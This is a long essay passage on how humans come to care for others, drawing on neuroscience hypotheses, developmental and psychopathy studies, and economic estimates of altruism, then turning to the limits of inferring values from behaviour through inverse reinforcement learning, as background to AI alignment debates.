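Monarchs had reason to fear rivals. In *Killing Kings*, Manuel Eisner (2011) found that about 15% of 1,513 European monarchs between AD 600 and 1800 were murdered. A younger brother is less of a threat when everyone already agrees that he isn't next in line. In *Delivering Stability*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs and found that those in countries where the eldest son inherited were less likely to be deposed.

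Kinship still seems to have held people back somewhat. Madsen and colleagues cite two historical studies that link it to people's willingness to murder political rivals. In one, Robin Dunbar, Amanda Clark and Nicola Hurst used the sagas to study killings among the Vikings and found that men tended to spare their close relatives unless they had a lot to gain, such as a title. We would expect this if the men cared about their relatives but cared more about some other things.

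Turner's thought experiment leaves out most of what made a sultan's brother unsafe. Turner's brother doesn't have to be the sort of man who wins a war of succession, and if his power is complete, Turner is no threat to him. Ottoman history is therefore weaker evidence against Turner's forecast than the nineteen coffins make it seem. But it does show how much a brother's safety depends on the ruler feeling secure. A dictator who merely suspected that his brother could be used against him would have the same reason to kill him as the sultans had, whatever he felt about him.

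Napoleon is a closer match for Turner's brother. He was devoted to his family, and his brothers were no danger to him. He made Joseph king of Naples and later of Spain, Louis king of Holland and Jérôme king of Westphalia. But Jérôme had married an American, Elizabeth Patterson, and Napoleon had the marriage annulled and found him a German princess. When Louis began to take the interests of the Dutch seriously, Napoleon drove him from the throne. Lucien, who refused to give up his wife, got no kingdom. Napoleon did all this partly for his empire, and we can't tell from his generosity how much he wanted his brothers to be happy. Either way, he decided what their happiness would consist of, and they had little chance of changing his mind.

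### Parents

The most common kind of nearly complete power over another person is a parent's power over a small child. The child can't leave, vote or hire a lawyer, and for the first year or so can't tell anyone how they are treated. Parents don't get this power by defeating rivals, and a two-year-old can't take it from them.

Most parents use this power largely for the child's benefit, and they spend a great deal of time and money doing so. According to the Pew Research Center, American mothers spent about 14 hours a week on child care in 2016 and fathers about 8. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015 to age eighteen.

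Some parents do serious harm. American authorities confirmed abuse or neglect of about 559,000 children in 2022, or 7.7 in every thousand, and estimated that 1,990 had died of it. Most cases involved neglect, and a parent was usually responsible. The share of children affected at some point in childhood is much larger, because new children are identified each year. Christopher Wildeman and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment Among US Children* that one child in eight would have a confirmed case by age eighteen. The true figure could be higher, since officials never hear about much of what happens at home.

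Those figures include some parents who are cruel and others who are ill, addicted or too poor to pay for childcare, and who may love their children as much as anyone does. The figures show that parents don't always treat the children in their power decently, but not how often this is because they don't care about them.

Many more parents hurt their children on purpose because they think it is good for them. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that six in ten of the world's children under five, nearly 400 million, regularly suffer physical punishment or psychological aggression at home. Most of those parents very likely care about their children. Many would say that they hit a child because they care, and the king who feared for his daughter's soul would give much the same reason for the convent.

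In the 1960s most Swedish parents hit their small children, but by the end of the century few did. The decline began before 1979, when Sweden became the first country to ban the practice. Parents presumably loved their children just as much before the decline, and the children had always objected to being hit. The change came from other adults, who began to disapprove of hitting and said so in clinics, in newspapers and finally in law. An all-powerful brother would have to learn the same kind of lesson without anyone able to insist on it.

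## How a person comes to care

The Swedish parents learned a better way to treat children they already cared about. Few of them had needed lessons in caring, but they can't have been born caring about those particular children. In another 2022 essay, Turner and Quintin Pope, a fellow AI researcher, examined how such care develops.

Turner and Pope ask the reader to imagine a visiting alien whose people worked out long ago how to build minds with good values. The alien has forgotten the details, but it vaguely remembers that they wired in a few crude rewards, such as one for detecting a certain carbohydrate, and let the minds learn the rest. It can't promise that the method would work for smarter minds, but it leaves behind a few billion finished ones. Anyone hoping to build a machine that cares about people would want to study them. Turner and Pope think we are in roughly this position, since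 human beings are such minds.

They want an explanation of how a person comes to care about someone within one lifetime. Evolution may explain why people have brains that learn to care, but a woman's genes can't contain a description of her brother. She has to find out that he exists, and something has to make him matter to her. A full explanation would list the rewards she was born with, what she had to understand before they could attach to another person, and which experiences attached them. Turner admitted that he could explain only parts of this. One reader compared the essay to an announcement that atomic nuclei hold a lot of energy, which is true but not much use until somebody works out how to extract it.

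### Care between unequals

Another reader thought many researchers had already considered how people come to care about each other, and had concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't carry over to a much more powerful mind. People may treat one another well partly because they have similar power, and they treat animals, which have far less, much worse. This reader wouldn't expect much concern from someone who had always been able to end a conflict by destroying the other side.

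Others gave exceptions, such as loving parents and people who dote on their pets. One vegan said they saw animals as just as morally important as children, and guessed that an instinct for looking after babies had spread to animals.

Pope replied more generally that the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton. Until someone knows why some people care about the weak, he argued, nobody can say that the same process would fail in a stronger mind. He was also encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection finds somebody so much kinder than average, whatever produces kindness is probably not near its limit.

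The comparison with birds is fair, but it only gives us a reason to investigate, not to expect good news. The argument from selection is weaker. The tallest of a thousand men is about two metres tall, but that doesn't suggest a man could be twenty metres tall. Anyone who picked the kindest-looking person out of a thousand would also partly be selecting for skill at appearing kind, much as the raffle winner kept picking lucky widgets. The differences between people are still useful, because comparing those who care a great deal with those who hardly care at all may show what caring depends on.

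### Helping before the age of two

In a study by Warneken and Tomasello, eighteen-month-old toddlers fetched clothespins that an adult had dropped. Of the 24 toddlers, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or asked. They seldom fetched a clothespin that he had thrown down on purpose, so they had some idea of what he was trying to do and weren't simply tidying up or playing fetch.

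Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied what toddlers want when they help. People's pupils widen when they are aroused, and a camera can measure this in a child too young to answer questions. Two-year-olds watched an adult who couldn't reach something he needed. Some were free to help. Others were held back by a parent and saw either another adult help or nobody help. The children's pupils narrowed by similar amounts whether they had helped or someone else had, and stayed wider when nobody did.

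A child who wanted to be the helper, or to be thanked, should have been less satisfied when someone else helped. The toddlers resembled Batson's students, whose moods improved when another person's electric shocks were cancelled by chance. In a later experiment, Hepach and his colleagues found that two-year-olds' pupils also stayed wider when the adult got an object he had no use for, so just seeing something handed over apparently didn't satisfy them.

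However, pupil dilation shows only that a child is aroused, not what the arousal is about. A two-year-old who wanted only to end her own unease would show the same pattern if seeing an adult go unhelped made her uneasy. Hobbes could have explained her reaction as he explained his own gift to a beggar, which he said eased his distress at the man's misery.

Helping at eighteen months doesn't prove that people are born helpful, because by then a child has had a year and a half of smiles and praise. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) tested younger babies. They showed them a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. When the babies were allowed to reach for one of the two characters, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence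 that moral judgement starts before language.

The evidence that babies prefer helpers now looks much less secure. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) reports the results from 37 laboratories on five continents that ran the hill experiment to a common plan. They could include 567 babies, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About half saw the original story, and 49% of these chose the helper. The rest saw the characters push an object without eyes, and 56% of them chose the character that pushed it upwards. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The preference may still appear later, or be too weak for this method to detect, but the early results greatly overstated it.

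This doesn't cast doubt on the toddlers' helpfulness. Liking a helpful character is a judgement about someone else's conduct, and a child could fetch a clothespin without making one. But it does remove the best evidence that concern for others is present almost from birth. Children learn an enormous amount between six and eighteen months, and the experiments don't show how much of their helpfulness they learned in that time.

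After the first signs of helping, children seem to develop an understanding that other people like different things. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) had an adult act delighted by raw broccoli and disgusted by crackers, then hold out a hand for more. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her the crackers they preferred themselves, while eighteen-month-olds mostly gave her broccoli. Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, so it is uncertain when children stop giving others what they would want themselves. Children also seem to develop an interest in how they look to others. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, while chimpanzees behaved the same either way.

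### Steven Byrnes's two rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to write the kind of explanation that Turner and Pope asked for. His explanation is a hypothesis centred on a brain circuit that is his own conjecture, and much of the support he offers comes from everyday experience.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and acquires nearly all its knowledge during life. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions in the genes and sends out an internal signal, called reward, when, say, a hungry person eats. The person comes to see whatever she had in mind just before the signal as good, and ends up wanting it for its own sake.

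Byrnes proposes that one circuit in the steering part responds to other people. In his account, when a small boy sees his sister laughing, the sight calls up a faint version of the feeling, because he knows what it is like to laugh. The circuit detects that the feeling belongs to someone else, and that she is a friend, and it sends out reward. Because the boy was thinking about his sister being happy, her happiness comes to seem good. If she cries, the signal is negative, and her crying comes to seem bad. The more important she seems to him, the more his body reacts to her and the stronger the signal.

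In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts the circuit's output into four kinds, which depend on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you and bad when they aren't |
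| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy Reward would be of little use if it worked only on people in plain view. Byrnes uses the example of a big spider to explain how it extends further. Genes can build a detector for a visible spider, but not for one that you merely know is under the bed. If the brain made only the sight of spiders unpleasant, closing your eyes would be enough to stop the bad feeling. He suggests that the steering part therefore also takes input from a predictor in the learning part, which has learned that a hidden spider has a lot in common with a visible one. The thought of the spider then produces a real signal. In the same way, a woman whose brother is in hospital 500 miles away feels bad when she thinks of him.

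In Byrnes's account, she wants her brother to be well, and the reward signal explains how she came to want that. The account therefore doesn't support an egoist who says that she is only after the reward. But Byrnes thinks that desires fade if they stop predicting reward, so her concern would need the signal to keep coming, which an egoist would recognize as a weakness.

### Being approved of, and imagining it

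In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that wanting approval matters at least as much in human life as sympathy. Someone who finds it rewarding when friends are pleased with her will want to do things that please them, which is often what people mean by wanting to help. She will also want credit, avoid blame, and follow the customs of people she looks up to, as when a thirteen-year-old copies seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds.

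People can feel the approval of someone who is only in their thoughts, just as they can feel sympathy for someone who is. Picturing how you would look to a friend can give you a small reward at once, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is what pride is. It would also explain why people behave well when nobody will ever know. A woman who finds a wallet may still feel watched when she is certain that no one saw her pick it up, just as someone sitting on a box with a giant spider sealed inside may feel uneasy even when certain that it can't get out.

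Byrnes's account fits much of what economists and psychologists have found. Some students paid a dollar to leave a game rather than disappoint a stranger. When students flipped a coin to assign tasks, many cheated, but a separate group who sat facing a mirror did not. The account also fits the order in which children develop, if toddlers help out of sympathy before they care what others think of them. But the fit is loose. Byrnes also says that some people break rules once they are confident of getting away with it, so his account can explain both the students who cheated and those who didn't. A reader who otherwise admired the theory complained that Byrnes seemed to add parts to it as he went along. He accepted that explaining things after the fact is a risk. He also doubted that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he could easily think of an explanation for either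 result.

People could also come to care about approval without having a special circuit for it. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the usual view that humans inherit mechanisms specialized for handling rules, and proposes that culture plays a much larger part in producing them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, a claim compatible with either view. People might value approval simply because it has so often come with food, comfort and company.

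Byrnes answers that people learn thousands of useful habits but get attached to hardly any of them. It is usually wise to use a bookmark, but nobody feels guilty about leaving one out when a book is too fragile. People feel differently about being kind to others. A critic replied that children are taught to see hitting as wrong but get no moral teaching about bookmarks. Byrnes would still want to know why the moral teaching works. That is a reasonable question, but even if the teaching depends on some innate readiness to learn, that doesn't show it depends on the particular circuit he describes.

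If Byrnes is roughly right, sympathy and the desire for approval push a carer in different directions when the other person objects. Sympathy makes her want him to feel better, and by itself it would favour slipping a harmless happiness drug into a miserable friend's drink. He thinks the desire for approval usually stops her, because she can imagine how the friend would feel about her if he knew. So the part of her concern that responds to "stop!" may depend on other people's opinions. This is a problem for Turner, because a brother who ruled everything could get all the approval he liked from people who never contradicted him. Byrnes observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, since they can choose their company and everybody around them wants to please someone important.

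### Ways to stop feeling it

Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to relieve suffering, but it gives them just as good a reason not to notice it. Byrnes lists five ways in which the signal can fail when a friend or stranger is in trouble:

- you don't think about the person at all
- you think about them, but not as a person
- you see them as an enemy
- they seem unimportant to you
- you believe they are fine

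Each of these can happen innocently. But since sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant, people also have a motive to make them happen, and the easiest is to look away. Byrnes would predict the behavior of the shoppers who used another door to avoid a bell-ringer who spoke, and of the people who chose the less emotional appeal for a homeless man when helping him would take a lot of their time. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that they love their friends and are interested in people anyway.

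He also compares the sight of a suffering person to litter in a park. You might pick up a single wrapper that spoils the view, but if rubbish covers the grass, you go and sit somewhere else. By this reasoning, the people most distressed by others' suffering needn't be the most helpful, because they have the most to gain by shutting it out. That agrees with the finding that people who had given a kidney to a stranger felt less distress in emergencies than others did.

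The old idea that people suppress sympathy by ceasing to see others as human is now disputed. Psychologists used to support it by showing that people credit their own group with more of the feelings that only humans have, such as hope and remorse. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) challenge that reading in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*. People readily attribute jealousy and spite to the other side, and those feelings are distinctively human too. In Byrnes's terms, this looks more like seeing an enemy than failing to see a person. The difference matters because reminding someone that his enemies have rich inner lives won't help if those inner lives are why he enjoys hurting them.

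The account also predicts that people will sometimes help in misguided ways. The circuit responds to the feelings a person attributes to someone else, and unless she has learned otherwise, she attributes the feelings she would have herself. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begs him to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes says that he doesn't care about the boss, gives in, watches, and says again that he doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. The boy cares what Byrnes feels, since he wants him to watch only because he imagines Byrnes will be delighted, but he hasn't taken in that Byrnes feels no delight.

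Byrnes expects such mistakes to be most common among people who pay little attention to others, are unlike most people, or lack experience, and when the other person is too polite to object. The patient savers in Cologne who limited other people's options, and the aunts whose nieces never returned a scarf, fit this fairly well. But they would also fit any theory in which people start from their own tastes. The Cologne participants also had less excuse than the boy, since telling them what others had chosen didn't stop them.

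### Whether empathy comes free

Byrnes assumes that people need a special brain mechanism to care about each other. Beren Millidge (2023), another AI researcher, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that they don't, because a brain that learns in the ordinary way will feel for others unless something prevents it.

The argument begins with the brain's rewards, which are few and simple, while the situations it can represent are endless. The brain therefore has to learn to estimate how rewarding a new situation will be from its similarity to old ones. An efficient brain will also use overlapping concepts for "I am eating chocolate" and "she is eating chocolate", because unrelated concepts would take twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. Because of this overlap, the brain's estimate of the value of her eating chocolate includes some of the pleasure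 of eating it oneself, so a person whose rewards are entirely selfish ends up pleased for somebody else.

Millidge draws several predictions from this. People should feel more for those who resemble them, and they do. Concern should come in degrees, and it should be common among animals whose brains work this way. Rats, for instance, will refrain from pressing a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat.

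Byrnes replied that such empathy would teach itself out of existence. Suppose a girl sees her friend eating chocolate and her brain predicts a reward of 0.8, on a scale where eating it herself is worth 1. No chocolate arrives. In the simplest kind of learning, the brain corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.1 × (reward received − old prediction)

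With a reward of zero, each disappointment cuts the prediction by 10%. After 20 disappointments it is 0.8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.10, and after 50 it is about 0.004. This can happen while the girl keeps her shared concept of eating chocolate. She only needs to keep track of who is eating it, which children soon learn to do. Byrnes makes the same point with tofu and feta, which look much alike. Someone who loves one may expect to like the other until the first bite, but not afterwards.

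Yet adults wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. Byrnes concludes that something must protect the feeling from correction. His best guess is that the brain detects when a feeling comes from imagining somebody else's state, and then withholds the error signal that would correct it. Millidge replies that the correction often happens, since people become hardened to things they see every day. Where it doesn't, Millidge suggests that another mechanism checks whether the other person is a friend or a rival and supplies a reward or punishment to match.

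That is a large concession, because such a mechanism is very close to Byrnes's circuit. By the end of the exchange, both thought that people understand others' feelings partly through their own, and that this alone wouldn't keep anyone caring. Some experimental support for the first point comes from Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015), who gave people a placebo painkiller. It made electric shocks hurt them less, and also made them feel less for another person getting shocks. Byrnes has the better argument on the second point, but it is an argument about how learning ought to work, and nobody has observed a child's empathy being either unlearned or protected.

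A third possibility, raised in the discussion of Byrnes's reply, is that the feeling needs no protection because it keeps being rewarded. A small child whose mother is happy gets fed and cuddled, and throughout life people tend to be nice to those who are nice to them. Byrnes objected that people drop other childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. He never drove a car as a boy, but began without a second thought when he was old enough. If kindness were such a habit, people should stop being kind whenever it went unrewarded, but Batson's students kept helping when they apparently had nothing to gain.

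### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy should help decide between these views. People with psychopathy are callous and manipulative and feel little guilt, but many of them understand others well. Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and a comparison group with neither. The boys with psychopathic tendencies were as good as the comparison group at working out what someone was thinking, but said they cared less about how their victims felt. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking, but their concern was similar to the comparison group's. So being good at knowing what another person feels is neither enough to produce concern nor necessary for it.

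Psychopaths' lack of empathy would not surprise Byrnes or Millidge, but they disagree about its cause. Millidge thinks it is one of several effects of a general fault in learning what is rewarding or punishing, and cites psychopaths' recklessness, flat emotions and difficulty in learning from punishment as evidence. Byrnes thinks their bodies react too weakly. Bodily arousal multiplies the output of the circuit he proposes, so weak arousal would make both sympathy and approval faint but leave hunger and most other drives normal.

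Byrnes uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that the best sign of a sociopath (Byrnes's preferred word) is an appeal for pity. Most people dislike looking pathetic, so they ask for pity sparingly, but someone who doesn't mind how he looks can ask for it whenever it works. In a discussion of his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes adds that such people may still want to dominate others, a wish he attributes to a different drive from the wish to be admired.

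An experiment by Frank Schmauk (1970) comes close to testing the two explanations against each other. Psychopathic prisoners and other men had to learn a sequence of choices in which certain mistakes were punished. Some of the men got an electric shock, some lost money from a pile in front of them, and some heard the experimenter say that they were wrong. The psychopaths were poor at avoiding the shocks and the criticism, but they avoided losing money as well as the other men did.

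The psychopaths' success with money is hard to explain if they have a general fault in learning, and their indifference to criticism is what Byrnes would expect. The result with shocks is a problem for his account, because pain is not a social reward. He could say that dreading a shock also requires bodily arousal, which is plausible, but then the weakness isn't confined to the circuit that makes people care about each other. The evidence also comes from one small study of prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths who have stayed out of prison.

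In a brain-imaging study, Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders short films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. The parts of the brain that respond when a person is touched or in pain were less active in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could apparently share another person's feelings but didn't do so unless asked. Millidge can take this as a sign that the shared representations are intact, and Byrnes can take it as a sign that something else has to activate them. The result doesn't show that trying to feel what the people in the films felt made the offenders care more about them.

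The people Pope wanted to study are at the other end of the scale. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The right amygdala, a region that helps people recognize fear, was larger in the donors than in a comparison group and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier studies had found it smaller and less responsive in psychopaths. This suggests that extreme kindness and extreme callousness may lie at opposite ends of one range, with most people in between, and that noticing another person's fear is related to where they fall. The scans can't show whether the donors were born with such brains or developed them over years of paying attention to other people.

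## Inferring what people value from what they do

Few people will ever have their brains scanned to find out how much they care about others, so we usually have to infer it from what they do. A machine that is supposed to act on people's values usually has to do the same. Economists have been estimating concern for others from people's choices for decades, and engineers use closely related methods to teach machines what people want.

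### Two choices and a number

Suppose Ruth compares her options by adding up two payoffs, with a weight on each:

value = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

If β is 0, she cares only about her own payoff. If it is 0.5, a dollar for the other person matters as much to her as a dollar for herself.

Ruth agrees to give up $2 so that a colleague gains $5. The colleague's gain must be worth at least as much to her as her own loss, so 5β ≥ 2(1 − β), and β is at least 2/7, or 0.29. She then refuses to give up $4 for the same $5 gain, so 5β < 4(1 − β), and β is below 4/9, or 0.44. More choices would narrow the range. The ratio β ÷ (1 − β), which is the most she would give up for each dollar the other person gains, is often easier to think about. For Ruth it is between 40 and 80 cents.

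Nora doesn't care about the colleague at all, so her β is 0. But she likes people to see her giving, and this is worth $3 to her. She will therefore pay $2 for it but not $4, as would anyone who values being seen to give at between $2 and $4. If we suppose that Ruth's β is 0.375, the two women choose like this:

| | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Give up $2, others watching | Yes | Yes |
| Give up $4, others watching | No | No |
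| Give up $2, nobody watching | Yes | No |
| Give up $4, nobody watching | No | No |

Watching Ruth and Nora make more choices in public may not help tell them apart. It would if Nora gave away her $2 just to be seen giving, even when the colleague stood to gain only 50 cents, because Ruth would keep the money. But onlookers are less impressed by a pointless gift. Suppose Nora's satisfaction depends on how much good people see her do, and each dollar of good is worth 60 cents to her. Ruth would also give up 60 cents for each dollar the colleague gained, since 0.375 ÷ 0.625 is 0.6. The two would then make the same choices whenever anyone was watching, whatever the amounts, and an economist who followed their public choices for years would report the same β for both.

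Most people are presumably somewhere between the two. If we don't know how much someone values being seen giving, her $2 gift no longer sets a lower limit on β. If her friends sneer at soft-hearted people, her refusal to give $4 doesn't set an upper limit either. Private choices would help, though not completely, because Nora may also want to think of herself as generous, even when nobody else is watching.

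### What economists have estimated

Before measuring someone's generosity, it is worth checking that her choices are consistent. If a student picks division A of some money when she could have had B, and later picks B when she could have had A with money left over, no stable set of preferences explains both choices. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, looked for such contradictions in the choices of 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner eight or eleven times. The tokens were often worth more to one of them than to the other, so giving up a dollar could give the partner anything from 25 cents to $4.

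Only 18 students contradicted themselves, three of them seriously. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students who chose at random, 78% contradicted themselves over eight decisions. So people's generosity is consistent, and it responds to what giving costs and how much good it does.

The students' giving doesn't always follow Ruth's formula, though. The formula predicts that when a dollar given is a dollar received, anyone with a β below 0.5 will keep everything and anyone with a β above 0.5 will give everything away. The students gave away 23% on average. Across all their decisions, 23% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14% always made the two payments equal, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more for it, as someone with a β of 0.5 might. The rest roughly followed one of these patterns. The students who made the payments equal have no single β, because the weight they put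 on the other person depends on who is ahead.

A few students seemed to put a negative weight on the other person's payment. In the last session, 34 students could reduce both people's payments by the same proportion. When the student would get $1 and her partner $13, seven students reduced both amounts.

Consistent choices don't show that anyone cares, because Nora's choices would be perfectly consistent too. Andreoni and Miller mention two experiments with stricter secrecy, in which people gave away 9% and 15%. They left these out of their comparisons because the secrecy seemed to change the situation so much. That is reasonable for predicting what happens in ordinary experiments, but the secret choices are more useful for estimating β. The figures suggest that between a third and three-fifths of the giving depended on somebody being able to find out, though this estimate is rough because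 the experiments used different people and procedures.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used a version of Ruth's formula with one weight for when a person is ahead of the other and another for when she is behind. It also allowed for returning kindness and unkindness. They had 174 students in Zurich make 117 choices between two divisions of money, and make the same choices again three months later. Since people are not perfectly reliable, the economists estimated the chance of each choice:

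chance of choosing X = e^(σ × value of X) ÷ (e^(σ × value of X) + e^(σ × value of Y))

Here σ measures how closely a person's choices follow her values. If σ is 0, she might as well flip a coin, and if it is very large, she nearly always takes the option she values more. Fourteen students switched back and forth so much that the economists had to leave them out. The other 160 fell into three types:

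| Type | Share | Would give up for the other's $1 when ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents (β = 0.46) | 19 cents (β = 0.16) |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents (β = 0.13) | 7 cents (β = 0.07) |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing to speak of | Would pay to reduce the other's money |

Nearly every student clearly belonged to one of three types, and the same three types appeared again after three months. When the economists used two or four types instead, the results changed a good deal between the sessions. Knowing a student's type helped predict what she would do in other games almost as well as a separate estimate for each student did. Based on their type, students who were averse to being behind should never have repaid a partner's trust, but they did when it cost them little enough.

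Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type in Zurich, while almost a quarter of Andreoni and Miller's American students looked perfectly selfish. The cost of giving may explain much of the difference, because a choice shows only whether someone cares enough to give at the price offered. Most of the American students never had a chance to give a dollar for less than 33 cents. A moderate altruist from Zurich, who will pay up to 15 cents to give a dollar, would have turned down every offer they had and looked perfectly selfish.

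The types also depend on who takes part. Fehr, Epper and Senn studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (2023). Across four datasets, 45% to 53% mostly wanted to make payments equal, even if they had to pay to reduce a richer person's money. Another 30% to 42% were altruistic, and 10% to 24% were mostly selfish.

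Fehr and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting choices people hadn't yet made. One used a formula like Ruth's, with separate weights for the three types. The other was a powerful general-purpose machine-learning method with no theory about how people weigh their own money against somebody else's. The machine-learning method reproduced at least 97% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only 28% to 33% of the new ones correctly, while the formula predicted 67% to 73% of them correctly. So a program can reproduce nearly all the choices it was trained on and still have learned little about the trade-off behind them. But even the new choices were anonymous decisions about dividing money, so the formula's success doesn't show that the same weights would apply at somebody's front door.

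### Telling values from mistakes

In machine learning, inferring what someone values from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a program analyzes how a person drives and infers the goals that best explain it. The standard approach calculates the probability of a choice with the same formula as the Zurich study. It assumes that people usually do what best serves their values and that their mistakes are random.

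People also make systematic mistakes, so a program needs to work out two things at once, what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They write R for a person's values, p for the way she turns values into actions, which they call her planner, and π for what she does:

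p(R) = π

The program sees only π. For any values R at all, some planner p would produce exactly this behaviour. These are four explanations of Ruth's $2 gift and everything else she does:

- She cares about her colleague and acts sensibly on it.
- She wants her colleague to be poor, and always does the opposite of what would achieve her aims.
- She wants nothing, and this is simply how she behaves.
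- She wants only to perform each particular action that she in fact performs.

The second explanation always works if the first does. Take a planner that treats any set of values the way Ruth's real planner would treat the opposite set, and call it −p. Give it the opposite of Ruth's values, and the two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last three explanations, although most people would dismiss them as needlessly strange. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The third and fourth are among the simplest possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour,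 and these two contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Ruth's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't prove that this always makes it longer, but they gave good reasons to expect it.

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, since the proof assumes that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, including in private. In the test that separated Ruth from Nora, for example, we conclude that Nora doesn't care when she keeps her $2 because nobody is watching. She could instead care as much as Ruth and become careless when she is alone. We are right to reject that explanation, but only because we assume that people pursue their aims about equally well whether or not anyone is looking.

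Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what someone wanted and where she went wrong. So we can still try to learn values despite this result, but someone has to supply the assumptions, and they may be wrong.

### How much a wrong assumption matters

Suppose a third woman, Clare, will give up as much as $3 for her colleague to get $5 when others are watching, but only $2 when nobody is. A program that ignores the audience would estimate her β as 0.375, but the true value is 0.29. If the audience had accounted for only 50 cents of the $3, her true β would have been 0.33, and the program's error would have been about half as large. In this case, the more accurately the program models Clare's motives, the more accurate its estimate becomes.

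Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even an arbitrarily small error in a program's model of a person can, in some cases, lead it to get the person's values badly wrong. But to construct such a case, they had to suppose that the person behaves oddly in exactly the actions the program happens to observe and nowhere else, which is extremely unlikely.

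They also proved a more hopeful result. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more valuable to someone never makes her turn away from it. For example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because she has come to like chocolate more. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the gap between the program's model of people's behavior and their actual behavior, so improving the model lowers the upper limit on the expected error.

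Hong and colleagues tested this on ten real people, who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. A program that treated them as expert pilots would get the pad's location wrong. The program's estimate steadily improved as the researchers replaced more of the imaginary expert's behaviour with the real players' behaviour.

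The position of a landing pad is a single number, though, and the researchers assumed that perfect knowledge of how people behave would be enough to identify their values. This assumption sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The researchers also note that their result limits the error in the inferred values, not the harm from acting on them. In some environments a small disagreement about values has large consequences, and nobody can rule these out without knowing where the machine will act. So the result doesn't settle the dispute between Turner and his critics, which is about those consequences.

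The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrong assumptions about people's irrationality damaged a program's estimates much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further off. A program that knows this learns little about how she would compare the two, but one that assumes she saw both concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the same way, a man who never plans more than a day ahead may never visit his aunt in another city, and a program that assumed he planned carefully would conclude that he doesn't care about her.

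A program can also be wrong about what somebody could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes her best available choice for the worst one and infers the opposite of what she wants. The dictator games show how easily this could happen with generosity. If a student leaves the money as it is, her β seems to be at most 0.5 when she could only have given some away, but at least 0.5 when she could only have taken some. An observer who doesn't know which game she is playing can't tell whether she was being mean or restrained.

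### Better evidence about concern

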